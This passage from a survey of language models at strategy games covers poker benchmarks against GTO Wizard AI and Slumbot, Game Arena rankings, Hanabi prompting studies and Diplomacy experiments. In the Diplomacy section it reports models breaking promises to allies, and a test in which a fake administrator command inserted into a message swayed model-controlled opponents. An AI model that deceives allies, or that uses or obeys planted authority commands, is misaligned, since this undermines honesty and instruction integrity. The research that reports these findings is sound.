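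GTO Wizard AI's code is private, so outsiders cannot calculate its exploitability. Provost and colleagues say it is close to zero but give no measurement. They call GTO Wizard AI the strongest no-limit program based on its 2022 match with Slumbot. That match is weak evidence, because the developers of Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL withheld their poker code and nobody else can arrange a match against those programs.

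These doubts affect the language models' scores less than one might expect. If GTO Wizard AI is further from equilibrium than the company believes, a perfect player could win money from it, and a model that loses to it is further from perfect play than its score indicates.

### How the matches worked

The matches followed the rules of the old Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and both players began every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. The software sent the models the state of the hand, the legal actions, and the smallest and largest bets allowed. Each hand was independent, so the models had no record of earlier hands to learn from.

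The prompt also identified the opponent, GTO Wizard, as "an AI solver trying to approximate a Nash Equilibrium" and gave the model the sole objective of maximising expected value against it. This wording matters when interpreting the models' style of play.

Reasoning made the test slow and expensive. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, Extra High, took 636 hours and cost $1,915, or nearly eight minutes and 38 cents per hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in 20 hours for $72.

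### The scores

The table combines these results with two later ones. In April and May 2026, Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same opponent for at least 5,000 hands each, giving the models only the game state and a generic poker instruction. The intervals are 1.96 times the standard errors from the detailed results.

| Player | Tester | Result in bb/100 (95% interval) |
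|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Extra High reasoning | Li and colleagues | −13.2 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-5.3, Extra High reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −16.0 ± 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues | −17.0 ± 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Extra High reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −17.8 ± 7.3 |
| GPT-5.3, High reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −18.2 ± 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Provost and colleagues | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
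| Claude Opus 4.5 | Provost and colleagues | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Provost and colleagues | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Provost and colleagues | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Provost and colleagues | −39.2 ± 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Provost and colleagues | −41.4 ± 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −57.5 ± 13.5 |
| Grok 4, High reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
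| GPT-4o | Provost and colleagues | −60.9 ± 15.0 |
| *Always folds* | Provost and colleagues | −64.6 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −107.9 ± 17.8 |
| GPT-4 | Provost and colleagues | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Provost and colleagues | −189.7 ± 29.9 |
| *Always checks or calls* | Provost and colleagues | −241.0 ± 26.2 |
| *Acts at random* | Provost and colleagues | −284.9 ± 29.6 |
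| *Always bets everything* | Provost and colleagues | −380.6 ± 4.3 |

A player that always folded lost less than the theoretical 75 bb/100 because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds its small blind. Grok 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did no better than this player, within the margin of error, and three other models lost more than it did.

The difference between any two of the first seven entries could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 trailed GPT-5.3 by 1.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 4.8. Li and colleagues find it paradoxical that GPT-5.4 and the Claude models did worse than GPT-5.3, and suggest that deeper reasoning may make it harder for a model to settle on the consideration that should decide a hand, but the results may not need such an explanation.

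The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from GPT-5.4, which lost 57.5 bb/100 with reasoning switched off and 17.8 bb/100 at the Extra High setting, a difference of about five standard errors. Raising the setting from High to Extra High had no detectable effect on GPT-5.3's score, although the Extra High run cost more than three times as much.

Provost and colleagues stress the speed of progress, from −136 to −16 bb/100 in two years and nine months. Reasoning accounts for only part of that gain. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was already 79 bb/100 better than GPT-4, and reasoning added another 40.

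Newer scores are scarce. In mid-2026, GTO Wizard advertised live rankings on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* and said that every major language model had taken the test and "None have won", but the table was still empty. The results above include no GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models.

### How the losses compare with professional play

At a loss rate of 16 bb/100, a player loses a full starting stack of 200 big blinds every 1,250 hands. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at about 5 bb/100, so GPT-5.3 lost about three times as fast as such a player wins.

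The two numbers aren't comparable, however, because professionals win their 5 bb/100 from weaker opponents. Against a true equilibrium strategy, no player can average more than zero over both seats. Provost and colleagues tested no people, so their table doesn't show how far a model is from a professional.

In 2017, four leading heads-up specialists lost 14.7 bb/100 to Libratus, which is close to GPT-5.3's loss to GTO Wizard AI. The comparison is rough because the specialists' result has a 95% interval of ±7.6 bb/100, and the two programs have never played each other, so one may win more from the same mistakes. A fair comparison would need professionals to play several thousand hands against GTO Wizard AI under the same scoring.

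### Misread cards

Some of the models' losses began with misread cards. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 mistook two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. For example, it treated the Queen of diamonds and the 9 of spades as a suited Queen-9, a somewhat better hand because it makes flushes more often. The model usually made the mistake as soon as it received its cards, and the error then affected its reasoning for the rest of the hand. Provost and colleagues saw such errors in every language model they tested.

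In other, worse errors, the models misread the cards. Claude Opus 4.5 once misread an 8 on the board as a King and concluded that the board held a pair of Kings. Gemini 3 Pro misread a 5 on the board as a Queen. GPT-4 counted five 5s on a board that had three and concluded that both players held the same unbeatable hand. Li and colleagues quote a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three 4s but misread its hand as a King and a Queen that had missed the board completely.

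Suit errors probably don't explain most of GPT-5.3's losses. If they caused the entire loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands, the two misread hands in every 100 would have to cost eight big blinds each. A mistake about whether two cards share a suit rarely changes a hand's value by nearly that much. Provost and colleagues also conclude that misreading explains only part of the gap.

### Bets that give the hand away

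Provost and colleagues then charted how each model played all 169 kinds of starting hand. In the big blind and facing a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent can exploit this by folding everything but a strong hand to a re-raise, and by betting more aggressively on the later rounds after a call, since GPT-5.3 probably does not hold two aces.

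GTO Wizard AI avoids this by mixing. It sometimes re-raises with weaker hands and chooses its action at random with many hands. The language models mixed much less. Provost and colleagues think the models look for the most profitable action for the hand they hold, without accounting for how they would play the other hands they might have held. They conclude that the models are probably very easy to exploit.

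The prompt may have encouraged this style. It told the models to maximise their winnings against a fixed equilibrium opponent, and against such an opponent, always picking one of the best actions does as well as mixing them. The charts show that the models played predictably, but not that they would be unable to mix their actions if asked to avoid revealing their cards.

### What a fixed opponent cannot punish

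GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to the player it faces, so a match against it detects only mistakes that lose value outright. The reason is easiest to see by adding up a player's losses one decision at a time. If the opponent's strategy is a fixed equilibrium, then over both seats the player loses, on average,

L = Σ_I r(I) × Σ_a p(a | I) × [v(I) − u(I, a)].

Here r(I) is how often the player reaches information set I, and p(a | I) is the probability that they choose action a there. The value u(I, a) is the average result of taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, and v(I) is the value of the best action available.

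At equilibrium, a player mixes only between actions of equal value, so the bracket is zero for each of them and changing their proportions adds nothing to L. A model that always calls with a hand it should re-raise half the time loses nothing to GTO Wizard AI. It loses chips only when it chooses an action worse than the best one, such as folding when it should call or raise.

An adapting opponent can win more from the same bad proportions than an equilibrium opponent does. In Kuhn poker, the never-bluffer broke even with an equilibrium opponent but lost 1/12 of a chip per hand to a best responder. A best responder by definition wins at least as much as any other opponent, so each model's loss to GTO Wizard AI is a lower bound on its exploitability, apart from sampling error. For GPT-5.3 that bound is about 16 bb/100.

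The most an opponent could win from the model could be far higher than what a near-optimal program wins. Slumbot's 2016 version lost 402 bb/100 to local best response, while Slumbot lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI in 2022. A real opponent would win less than the maximum because it would first have to learn the model's habits.

Measuring these weaknesses directly would be expensive. Local best response requires knowing what the tested player would do with every hand it might hold, and there are 1,326 possible hands before any shared cards appear. At GPT-5.4's price of 38 cents a hand, sampling one line of play for each would cost about $500 for every hand of the match, and estimating probabilities would require many samples for each.

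Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to compare a model with a solver at selected decisions. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that earlier tests scored only the chosen action or the match result, without checking every probability in the solver's mixed strategy. Provost and colleagues hope to add opponent modelling to GTO Wizard AI, which would let their test also detect when a model chooses an action too often or too rarely.

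### Do language models now beat Slumbot?

Slumbot lost 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 in its 2022 match with GTO Wizard AI. Five of the plainly prompted entries in the table lost less. Li and colleagues report even smaller losses for models they gave expert poker rules, and present this as evidence that language models can outperform Slumbot, though they acknowledge the comparison is indirect.

The differences for plainly prompted models are too small to support even a ranking by losses. GPT-5.5 finished 6.2 bb/100 ahead of Slumbot. If the ±4.1 is one standard error, as Li and colleagues treat it, that lead has a standard error of about 4.8. The opponent may also have changed, since GTO Wizard continues to develop the program and its leaderboard lists the version each player faced. If the 2026 version is stronger than the 2022 version, Slumbot might lose more to it today.

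Results against a common opponent do not determine who would win a direct match. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, and another always chooses paper but also gives away 0.1 points each round. Against an equilibrium opponent, who chooses at random, the first breaks even and the second loses 0.1 points a round. But when the two play each other, the second wins 0.9 points a round.

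Something similar could happen in poker, in either direction. GTO Wizard AI can bet any amount, which exposes how Slumbot rounds unfamiliar bets, while a language model that sticks to ordinary bet sizes might never expose this. Slumbot does not adapt during a match, so it would not deliberately exploit a model's predictable re-raises.

Direct matches have so far been too short to measure skill or have used other kinds of model. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports 100-hand matches between Slumbot and each of nine language models. GPT-5 lost 73 bb/100, while GPT-5 mini won 236 and Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, won 154. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 100 hands is 130 bb/100, so these results provide almost no evidence about skill. The software also checked or called for a model whenever the reply was too long or the software could not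 find an action in it. This happened in more than half of one Qwen model's decisions.

Two language models trained specifically on poker have played longer matches. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, a page that collects published results, lists wins of 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100 for SpinGPT over 30,000 hands and 15.8 ± 4.9 for PokerGPT over 10,000. PokerGPT's interval is suspiciously narrow, since an ordinary chip count over 10,000 hands would give about ±25.

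Even if both wins are real, the models may simply have found bets that Slumbot handles badly, so the wins don't show that these models are better than ReBeL, which beat Slumbot by only 4.5 bb/100. They also don't show how a general model would do. Testing whether GPT-5.5 beats Slumbot would require tens of thousands of hands between the two, or fewer with AIVAT and access to Slumbot's probabilities.

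### Game Arena: 900,000 hands without a specialist

Google DeepMind and Kaggle tested language models against one another on a much larger scale. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the poker contest on 2 February 2026, along with three days of livestreamed matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later published the full results. Each of the ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model, for a total of 900,000 hands.

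The format gave the models more chance to adapt than the GTO Wizard test did. Each pair played in blocks of 100 hands, and both players could read the full record of the block so far. After every hand, the software revealed both players' private cards, even if one player had folded. In an ordinary game, a player who folds keeps their cards secret, so it takes much longer to learn how often they bluff.

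The prompt, which professional players helped write, told the models to play near equilibrium by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Both players started each hand with 100 big blinds, and each pair played every block of hands twice, as duplicate deals.

| Model | Result in bb/100 (95% interval) | Raises first from the small blind | Folds the big blind to a raise | Re-raises from the big blind |
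|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 (40 to 54) | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 (22 to 38) | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 (15 to 39) | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 (12 to 24) | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 (6 to 20) | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 (0 to 12) | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 53% | 44% | 6% |
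| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 was clearly the best of the ten. It won between 57% and 76% of the blocks against each opponent, and its interval does not overlap with any other model's. The ranking below it is less certain, because the intervals for o3 and Grok 4 overlap heavily, as do those for the two Claude models.

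Aggression before the flop does not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both raised more than 90% of their hands from the small blind, yet finished 141 bb/100 apart. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that decisions after the flop may explain much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro played too passively before the flop. It folded its big blind to 44% of raises and re-raised only 6% of the time, so opponents could often win the blinds just by raising.

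The models also played very differently from one another. Grok 4 re-raised from the big blind more than nine times as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, so they can hardly both have been close to equilibrium, although their opponents' habits gave each some reason to deviate from it.

The ten results add up to zero, apart from rounding, so Game Arena ranks the models without measuring how far any of them is from strong play. GPT-5.2's +46.6 does not mean it plays better than a professional who wins 5 bb/100, because the professional faces much better opponents. If all ten models had made the same serious mistakes, the results would not have shown it.

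Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took part in both this contest and the GTO Wizard test. Grok 4 finished ahead of the other two on Game Arena but behind both against GTO Wizard AI. Besides the differences in format, Grok 4's style is a likely reason. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues judge that its constant re-raising worked mainly because it exploited weaker opponents. A near-equilibrium opponent does not fold too often, so the same re-raises with bad hands lose chips.

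The published ranking is also dated, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released it in September 2026 but chose from the models available in February. GPT-5.2, the winner, did not play in the GTO Wizard test, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 on Game Arena cannot be converted into a GTO Wizard score.

### Smaller contests and their rankings

The 2025 online contest PokerBattle shows how much the number of hands matters. Nine language models each started with $100,000 and played for a week. According to Feedbagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, o3 finished first with $136,691 after 3,799 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished $3,050 behind, and Llama 4 lost everything.

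If the standard deviation is 13 big blinds per hand, as in heads-up play, a result over PokerBattle's 3,799 hands has a standard error of about 21 bb/100. On Game Arena, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 17 bb/100 apart, a difference too small for PokerBattle to detect reliably. PokerBattle's ranking near the top is therefore mostly uninformative, even though Game Arena also put o3 ahead.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) ranked 17 models from 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2 came first, as it did on Game Arena, so its lead there is less likely to be a product of one format. Other models' results differed more between the two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash, sixth on Game Arena, came third on Poker Agent by playing few hands and betting cautiously. DeepSeek V3.2 also rated well on Poker Agent but lost money on Game Arena.

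The format may explain part of this. In the Vals AI games, players kept their chips from one hand to the next and dropped out if they lost them all, so caution had a benefit that it doesn't have when stacks reset after every hand. Luck also explains part of it, since Vals AI found that changing only the shuffle could greatly change one model's final chip count.

The models' ranking can also change with the measure used. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran seven models through 50 tournaments, totaling 1,000 hands, and scored nine aspects of their play. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of the nine scores. Grok had the best average and came second in chips. Memory that lasted between games helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. However, 1,000 hands are too few to be confident about any ranking by chips.

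## 2025–2026: Language models at Hanabi and Diplomacy

In poker, every language model played against the same near-optimal program. Tests in Hanabi and Diplomacy have been less direct. Hanabi has no opponent, so researchers compare a team's score with those of trained agents and people. The best language models of 2025 averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, while search-based programs average over 23 and experienced people roughly 18 to 23. In Diplomacy, general language models have mostly played one another. The main tests of the full game, with conversation, included neither Cicero nor human opponents.

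### Three ways to prompt a Hanabi player

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models from 2024 and 2025 at Hanabi, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and presented the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each team consisted of two to five separate copies of the same model. Every model played ten games at each team size, with the same ten shuffles as the other models, for a total of 40 games under each prompt. On every turn, the model received a list of legal moves, rated each from −1 to 1 and chose one.

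The prompts differed mainly in how much of the bookkeeping the game software did. The most basic prompt, Watson, gave a model its teammates' cards, the discards, the remaining tokens and lives, and whatever hints had directly revealed about each hand. The Sherlock prompt added a list of the colours and ranks that each card could still have, given the hints so far. It also included general strategy advice and an instruction to work out probabilities step by step.

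The third prompt, Mycroft, no longer included the lists or what a model's teammates knew. The model had to write its own notes on what each player knew and keep track of cards changing position as players drew new ones. On its next turn, it received those notes along with the previous game position, its ratings, its move and its reasoning.

Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate names red. Under Watson, everyone reads that the second card is red. Under Sherlock, everyone also reads that the first card is not red. Under Mycroft, each model must work out itself that the first card is not red and keep that in its notes, in games that often last more than 60 turns.

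### Scores

Under Watson, models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and most of the others scored below 10. Scores were highest under Sherlock. Grok 3 Mini averaged 18.0 points with three players and 17.4 with four, the best results for those team sizes. Across all team sizes, it averaged about 17, and o4-mini averaged about 15.

To compare the models with human players, Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores that people had logged on BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game hobbyists. The best models scored around the 25th percentile.

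In two-player Hanabi, trained agents that take every hint literally score higher than any language model in the study, so a lack of clever conventions cannot fully explain the language models' shortfall.

Some of the weaker models made basic mistakes. One tried to play a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, with the explanation that this would add three points, although the prompt required stacks to go up one card at a time. Teams of Llama 4 Maverick or Mistral Medium 3 typically lost all their lives within 20 to 25 turns.

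The newest models in the study date from mid-2025. Poker scores improved considerably over the following year, so models from late 2026 may well do better at Hanabi too, but this study cannot show by how much.

### Supplied deductions and self-kept notes

The richer prompt helped only some models. Moving from Watson to Sherlock raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini by 2.7 points on average, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Nearly all the models that did not reason at length got worse. Grok 3 lost 3.9 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1. Ramesh and colleagues found that such models followed simple instructions well but became confused when prompted to calculate probabilities, and then lost lives in the game sooner.

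Sherlock changed several things at once, so these results do not isolate the effect of the deductions. A smaller experiment came closer to isolating it. Grok 3 Mini played the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. One of these prompts, taken from an earlier test called SPIN-Bench, also lists the possible colours and ranks of each card.

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
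| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the deductions | 15.4 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

The score rose slightly when the deductions were removed from the SPIN-Bench prompt, so the model apparently made little use of them without Sherlock's instruction to calculate with them. Differences of about a point are uncertain, however, because each average comes from only ten games and all the games used the same shuffle. One game that ended with 3 points also lowered the Watson average, which would otherwise be 13.2.

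The models' scores fell further when they had to keep their own notes. Ramesh and colleagues gave the Mycroft prompt to four of the best models and compared their scores with those under Sherlock. The average score fell by 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok 3 Mini, and about 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored similarly when the software did the bookkeeping could therefore be several points apart when they did it themselves.

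The notes suggest the same cause. The researchers used o4-mini to compare the notes from some five-player games with the software's own record. It gave Grok 3 Mini's notes an overall rating of 0.46 and its own notes 0.25. A language model is an imperfect judge, particularly of its own work, but o4-mini, which had the lower-rated notes, also lost more points.

Extra computation could partly make up for a poor prompt. When Grok 3 Mini generated five candidate moves and picked one, its score with the Watson prompt rose by about 1.5 points in teams of three or more. The gain with the Sherlock prompt was only 0.1, because the five candidates were usually almost identical.

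### DeepSeek R1's two scores

A year earlier, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models at Hanabi. The table gives the average scores of six of them.

| Model | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| o1-mini | 6.8 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| o3-mini | 8.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
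| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.2 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

DeepSeek R1 scored 6.0 with two players in SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 in the later study under the bare Watson prompt. Ramesh and colleagues take this gap as a sign that unstable test procedures can make models look worse than they are. The evidence that the prompt caused the gap is weak. Grok 3 Mini scored higher with the SPIN-Bench prompt than with Watson, and DeepSeek R1 scored 16.0 with three players in SPIN-Bench, so that prompt did not prevent it from playing well.

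Luck over a small number of games is a more likely explanation. Yao and colleagues do not state how many games each team played, but almost every average in their results is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with five games, and DeepSeek R1's 11.3 is consistent with three. With so few games, one or two early collapses could reduce a respectable average to 6. The scaffold does affect Hanabi scores, but the comparisons that held the model and the shuffles fixed are much better evidence of this.

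### Unfamiliar partners and larger teams

Language models do best relative to trained agents when they play with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok 3 Mini on teams where every other player was o4-mini, with each player keeping its own notes. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. The mixed teams scored in between, about 1.7 points above the o4-mini teams. By contrast, agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder lost most of their points when paired with separately trained copies.

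A likely reason is that the language models had never practised the game with copies of themselves, so they had no private conventions and interpreted hints using general knowledge that other models share.

The advantage is narrower than it may appear, because agents trained with Off-Belief Learning also cooperate well with separately trained copies. They score far higher than the mixed teams of language models, which averaged about 13 points. The experiment tested only one pair of models, and both followed the same instructions. It did not pair a language model with a trained agent or a person, so it does not show how well language models would cooperate with either.

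The language models' scores generally fell a little as teams grew. Ramesh and colleagues point out that R3D2, the trained agent that reads text, loses more in cross-play, falling from over 20 points with two players to about 15 with five. But the best language models also score close to 15 when five copies of the same model play together. The best networks of 2019, trained separately for each team size, lose only about one point between two players and five. The real advantage of a language model is that it can join a team of any size without further training.

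### Training a small model on o3's judgments

Ramesh and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate recorded turns by o3 and Grok 3 Mini. It learned to point out 1s early in the game and then play them, which it had rarely done before. However, its average score under Sherlock rose by only one point.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. The researchers started again from the original model, gave it about 6,000 recorded positions, and had it produce 16 answers to each. They rewarded it for choosing moves that o3 had rated highly.

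| Model | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 11.3 |

These gains, which Ramesh and colleagues highlight in their conference slides, brought the small model to within about three points of o4-mini. It also overtook GPT-4.1, the best of the models that do not reason at length, by 4.2 points under Sherlock. The small model played only five games per team size, but the shuffles were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised them.

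The positions came from just 160 games. The researchers also trained agents from scratch on 64,000 games per team size with MAPPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for teams. The agents' average score across the four team sizes never exceeded 6.4 points over any stretch of 6,400 games. This comparison shows how quickly each method learns, but not how strong it can become, because trained Hanabi agents normally need tens of millions of games. The small model also had an advantage because it had already learned from a great deal of text and received o3's assessment of every move.

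Training turned Qwen3-4B-Instruct into a specialist, though still a weak one, and the model kept its other abilities. It won about 72% of games in a cooperative number-guessing test, up from 61%, and did as well as before on competition mathematics.

### Diplomacy against passive neighbours

Diplomacy requires more planning, because a player must write valid orders for many units at once. Yao and colleagues first tested this skill alone. A language model played France, without negotiation, against six powers that never moved or built anything. It had 20 game years to capture the 18 supply centres needed to win. Only three of the ten models won: o1-preview in 7 years, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16. DeepSeek R1 finished with 16 centres and GPT-4o mini with 6.

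One person took the same test and won in 8 game years, but one player's result is not enough for a human baseline. The test also leaves out what makes Diplomacy difficult for people, because the neighbours don't fight back or break their word.

### The full game among language models

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Diplomacy, a scaffold that lets an ordinary language model play the full game without special training. The scaffold describes the board in text and lists each unit's legal orders, nearest enemies and nearest supply centres to capture. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Before giving orders, the players exchange three rounds of messages.

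In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score was

years survived + supply centres held + years remaining after a win.

The published scores imply that years are counted from 1900, so any model that survived to the end received 25 points just for surviving. The table gives 8 of the 12 published scores.

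| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The large models clearly did better than the small ones, but the test cannot rank the top five. Every opponent was a copy of the same modest model, so even the top score is not evidence of expert play. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, an error that specialist programs avoid by choosing only from legal orders.

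### Whether conversation helps

Two studies found signs that conversation holds some language models back in Diplomacy. In one test by Yao and colleagues, the tested model played Russia while GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku controlled two powers each. With negotiation, o1's final count fell from 17 supply centres to 10 and o1-preview's from 15 to 11, while GPT-4o's rose from 15 to 17 and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 16.

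Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction can disrupt a model's planning, but their own figures give reason for doubt. When negotiation was allowed, o1's success rate rose from 70 to 85% for moves and from 44 to 83% for attacks. Its rivals could also message one another and may have cooperated against it. More importantly, each result comes from one game, and a single betrayal can easily decide a game of Diplomacy.

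Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships can be a handicap, because a player becomes reluctant to take territory from its allies. The other powers remained unusually friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army. To test the idea, the researchers had o3 and Kimi K2 play without messages. In those games, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when messages were allowed.

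The idea is plausible but unproven. The relevant measure is the change in o3's lead, which is about 2.5 points. The reported p-values imply a standard error of nearly 3 points for that change, so chance could easily account for it.

### Prompts, promises and persuasion

The prompt had a much clearer effect. Without special instructions, models often ordered their units to stay where they were, which wastes turns. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, each time encouraging more aggressive play. In the last version, they told models that holding still never wins and that their units were conquerors rather than guards. Hold orders fell from 59% to 24% of Mistral Small's orders. Devstral Small, playing France, won 9 games out of 10 with the final prompt and 3 out of 10 with the original. If the prompt made no difference, a gap that wide would occur about one time in fifty.

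Part of the models' poor play was thus a habit that a few sentences could correct. The improvement may not carry over to stronger opponents, who are better able to punish reckless attacks.

The same study tracked promises in eight games for each of four models, using GPT-4o to find the promises and check them against the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 51%. Each of the four models broke between 66% and 76% of its promises of support but kept most of its promises to stay neutral.

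Duffy and colleagues call the broken promises betrayals and suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence could produce the same pattern, because staying neutral requires no action, while a support order must name the right units and regions, which the models often got wrong. A count of broken promises doesn't distinguish a model that deceived its ally from one that tried to help but wrote an invalid order.

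The opponents were also easy to manipulate. In a separate experiment, one model had to win over hostile powers that Mistral Small controlled. Inserting a fake administrator command into an ordinary message improved relations in 31% of attempts, while appeals to reason or fairness rarely worked. A model that does well against such opponents may be exploiting weaknesses that a human player would not have.

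In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared language models directly with people, but only on their messages. They took 1,000 negotiations from human games on webDiplomacy and had three small language models write the next reply. They then used a classifier to identify eight tactics, such as proposing moves, building rapport and apologising. The models used these tactics in different proportions from people, particularly reassuring others and sharing personal thoughts. Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages from successful turns narrowed the difference. The fine-tuned models did not play any games, so it is unknown whether they would win more often.

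### DipLLM against the Cicero family

The strongest results against specialist programs come from a language model trained for the game. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, worked on the version without messages. Their program, DipLLM, deals with the huge number of possible orders by choosing for one unit at a time. If a player has D units and the board is in state s, the probability of a full set of orders is

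P(a₁, …, a_D | s) = P(a₁ | s) × P(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × P(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_{D−1}),

where a₁ is the order for the first unit, and so on. With ten units and 26 possible orders each, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations, but the model only has to make ten choices among 26. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account, so the units can still work together.

To create training data, DipNet, the early imitation program, played games while piKL search estimated the value of its orders. DipLLM then learned to reproduce these orders by maximising the average of

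exp(Q_d) × log P(a_d | s, a₁, …, a_{d−1}).

Here Q_d is high when the search predicts that the order will lead to a good result and DipNet gives a high probability that a human player would choose it. Good orders therefore count for more in training than poor ones.

In the main test, one agent played against six copies of another, and no agent used search. An agent's score was the square of its supply centre count divided by the sum of the squared counts for all seven powers. An agent exactly as good as its opponents averages 14.3%.

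| Agent | Average score | Games won outright |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI, a version of DORA that starts from human games | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The standard errors are at most 0.3 percentage points, so DipLLM's lead over Cicero is small but reliable. DipLLM also won more than an equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that did use search, and took 10 to 20% of Cicero's computing time per turn.

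This result does not show that DipLLM is a better Diplomacy player than Cicero in general. The games had no messages, so Cicero could not draw on conversation. Xu and colleagues did not include Diplodocus, which came first in a tournament with people, or test DipLLM against human players. They say DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but they estimated Cicero's data from the hardware it used. DipLLM's data also depended on DipNet and piKL, two earlier products of specialist research.

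One of their control experiments comes closest to a direct match between a general language model and a specialist. Before any training on Diplomacy, the underlying model played against six copies of DipNet, the weakest agent in the table. It scored 0.2% when it had to give all its orders at once and 9.9% when the scaffold asked about one unit at a time, still below an equal share. After training, it scored 0.8% without the unit-by-unit method and 29.4% with it. The researchers used a model they could fine-tune themselves, so the result does not settle how o3 or a newer model would do against DipNet, let alone against Cicero in the full game.

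## 2025–2026: Trained agents and language models in the same Pokémon and card-game contests

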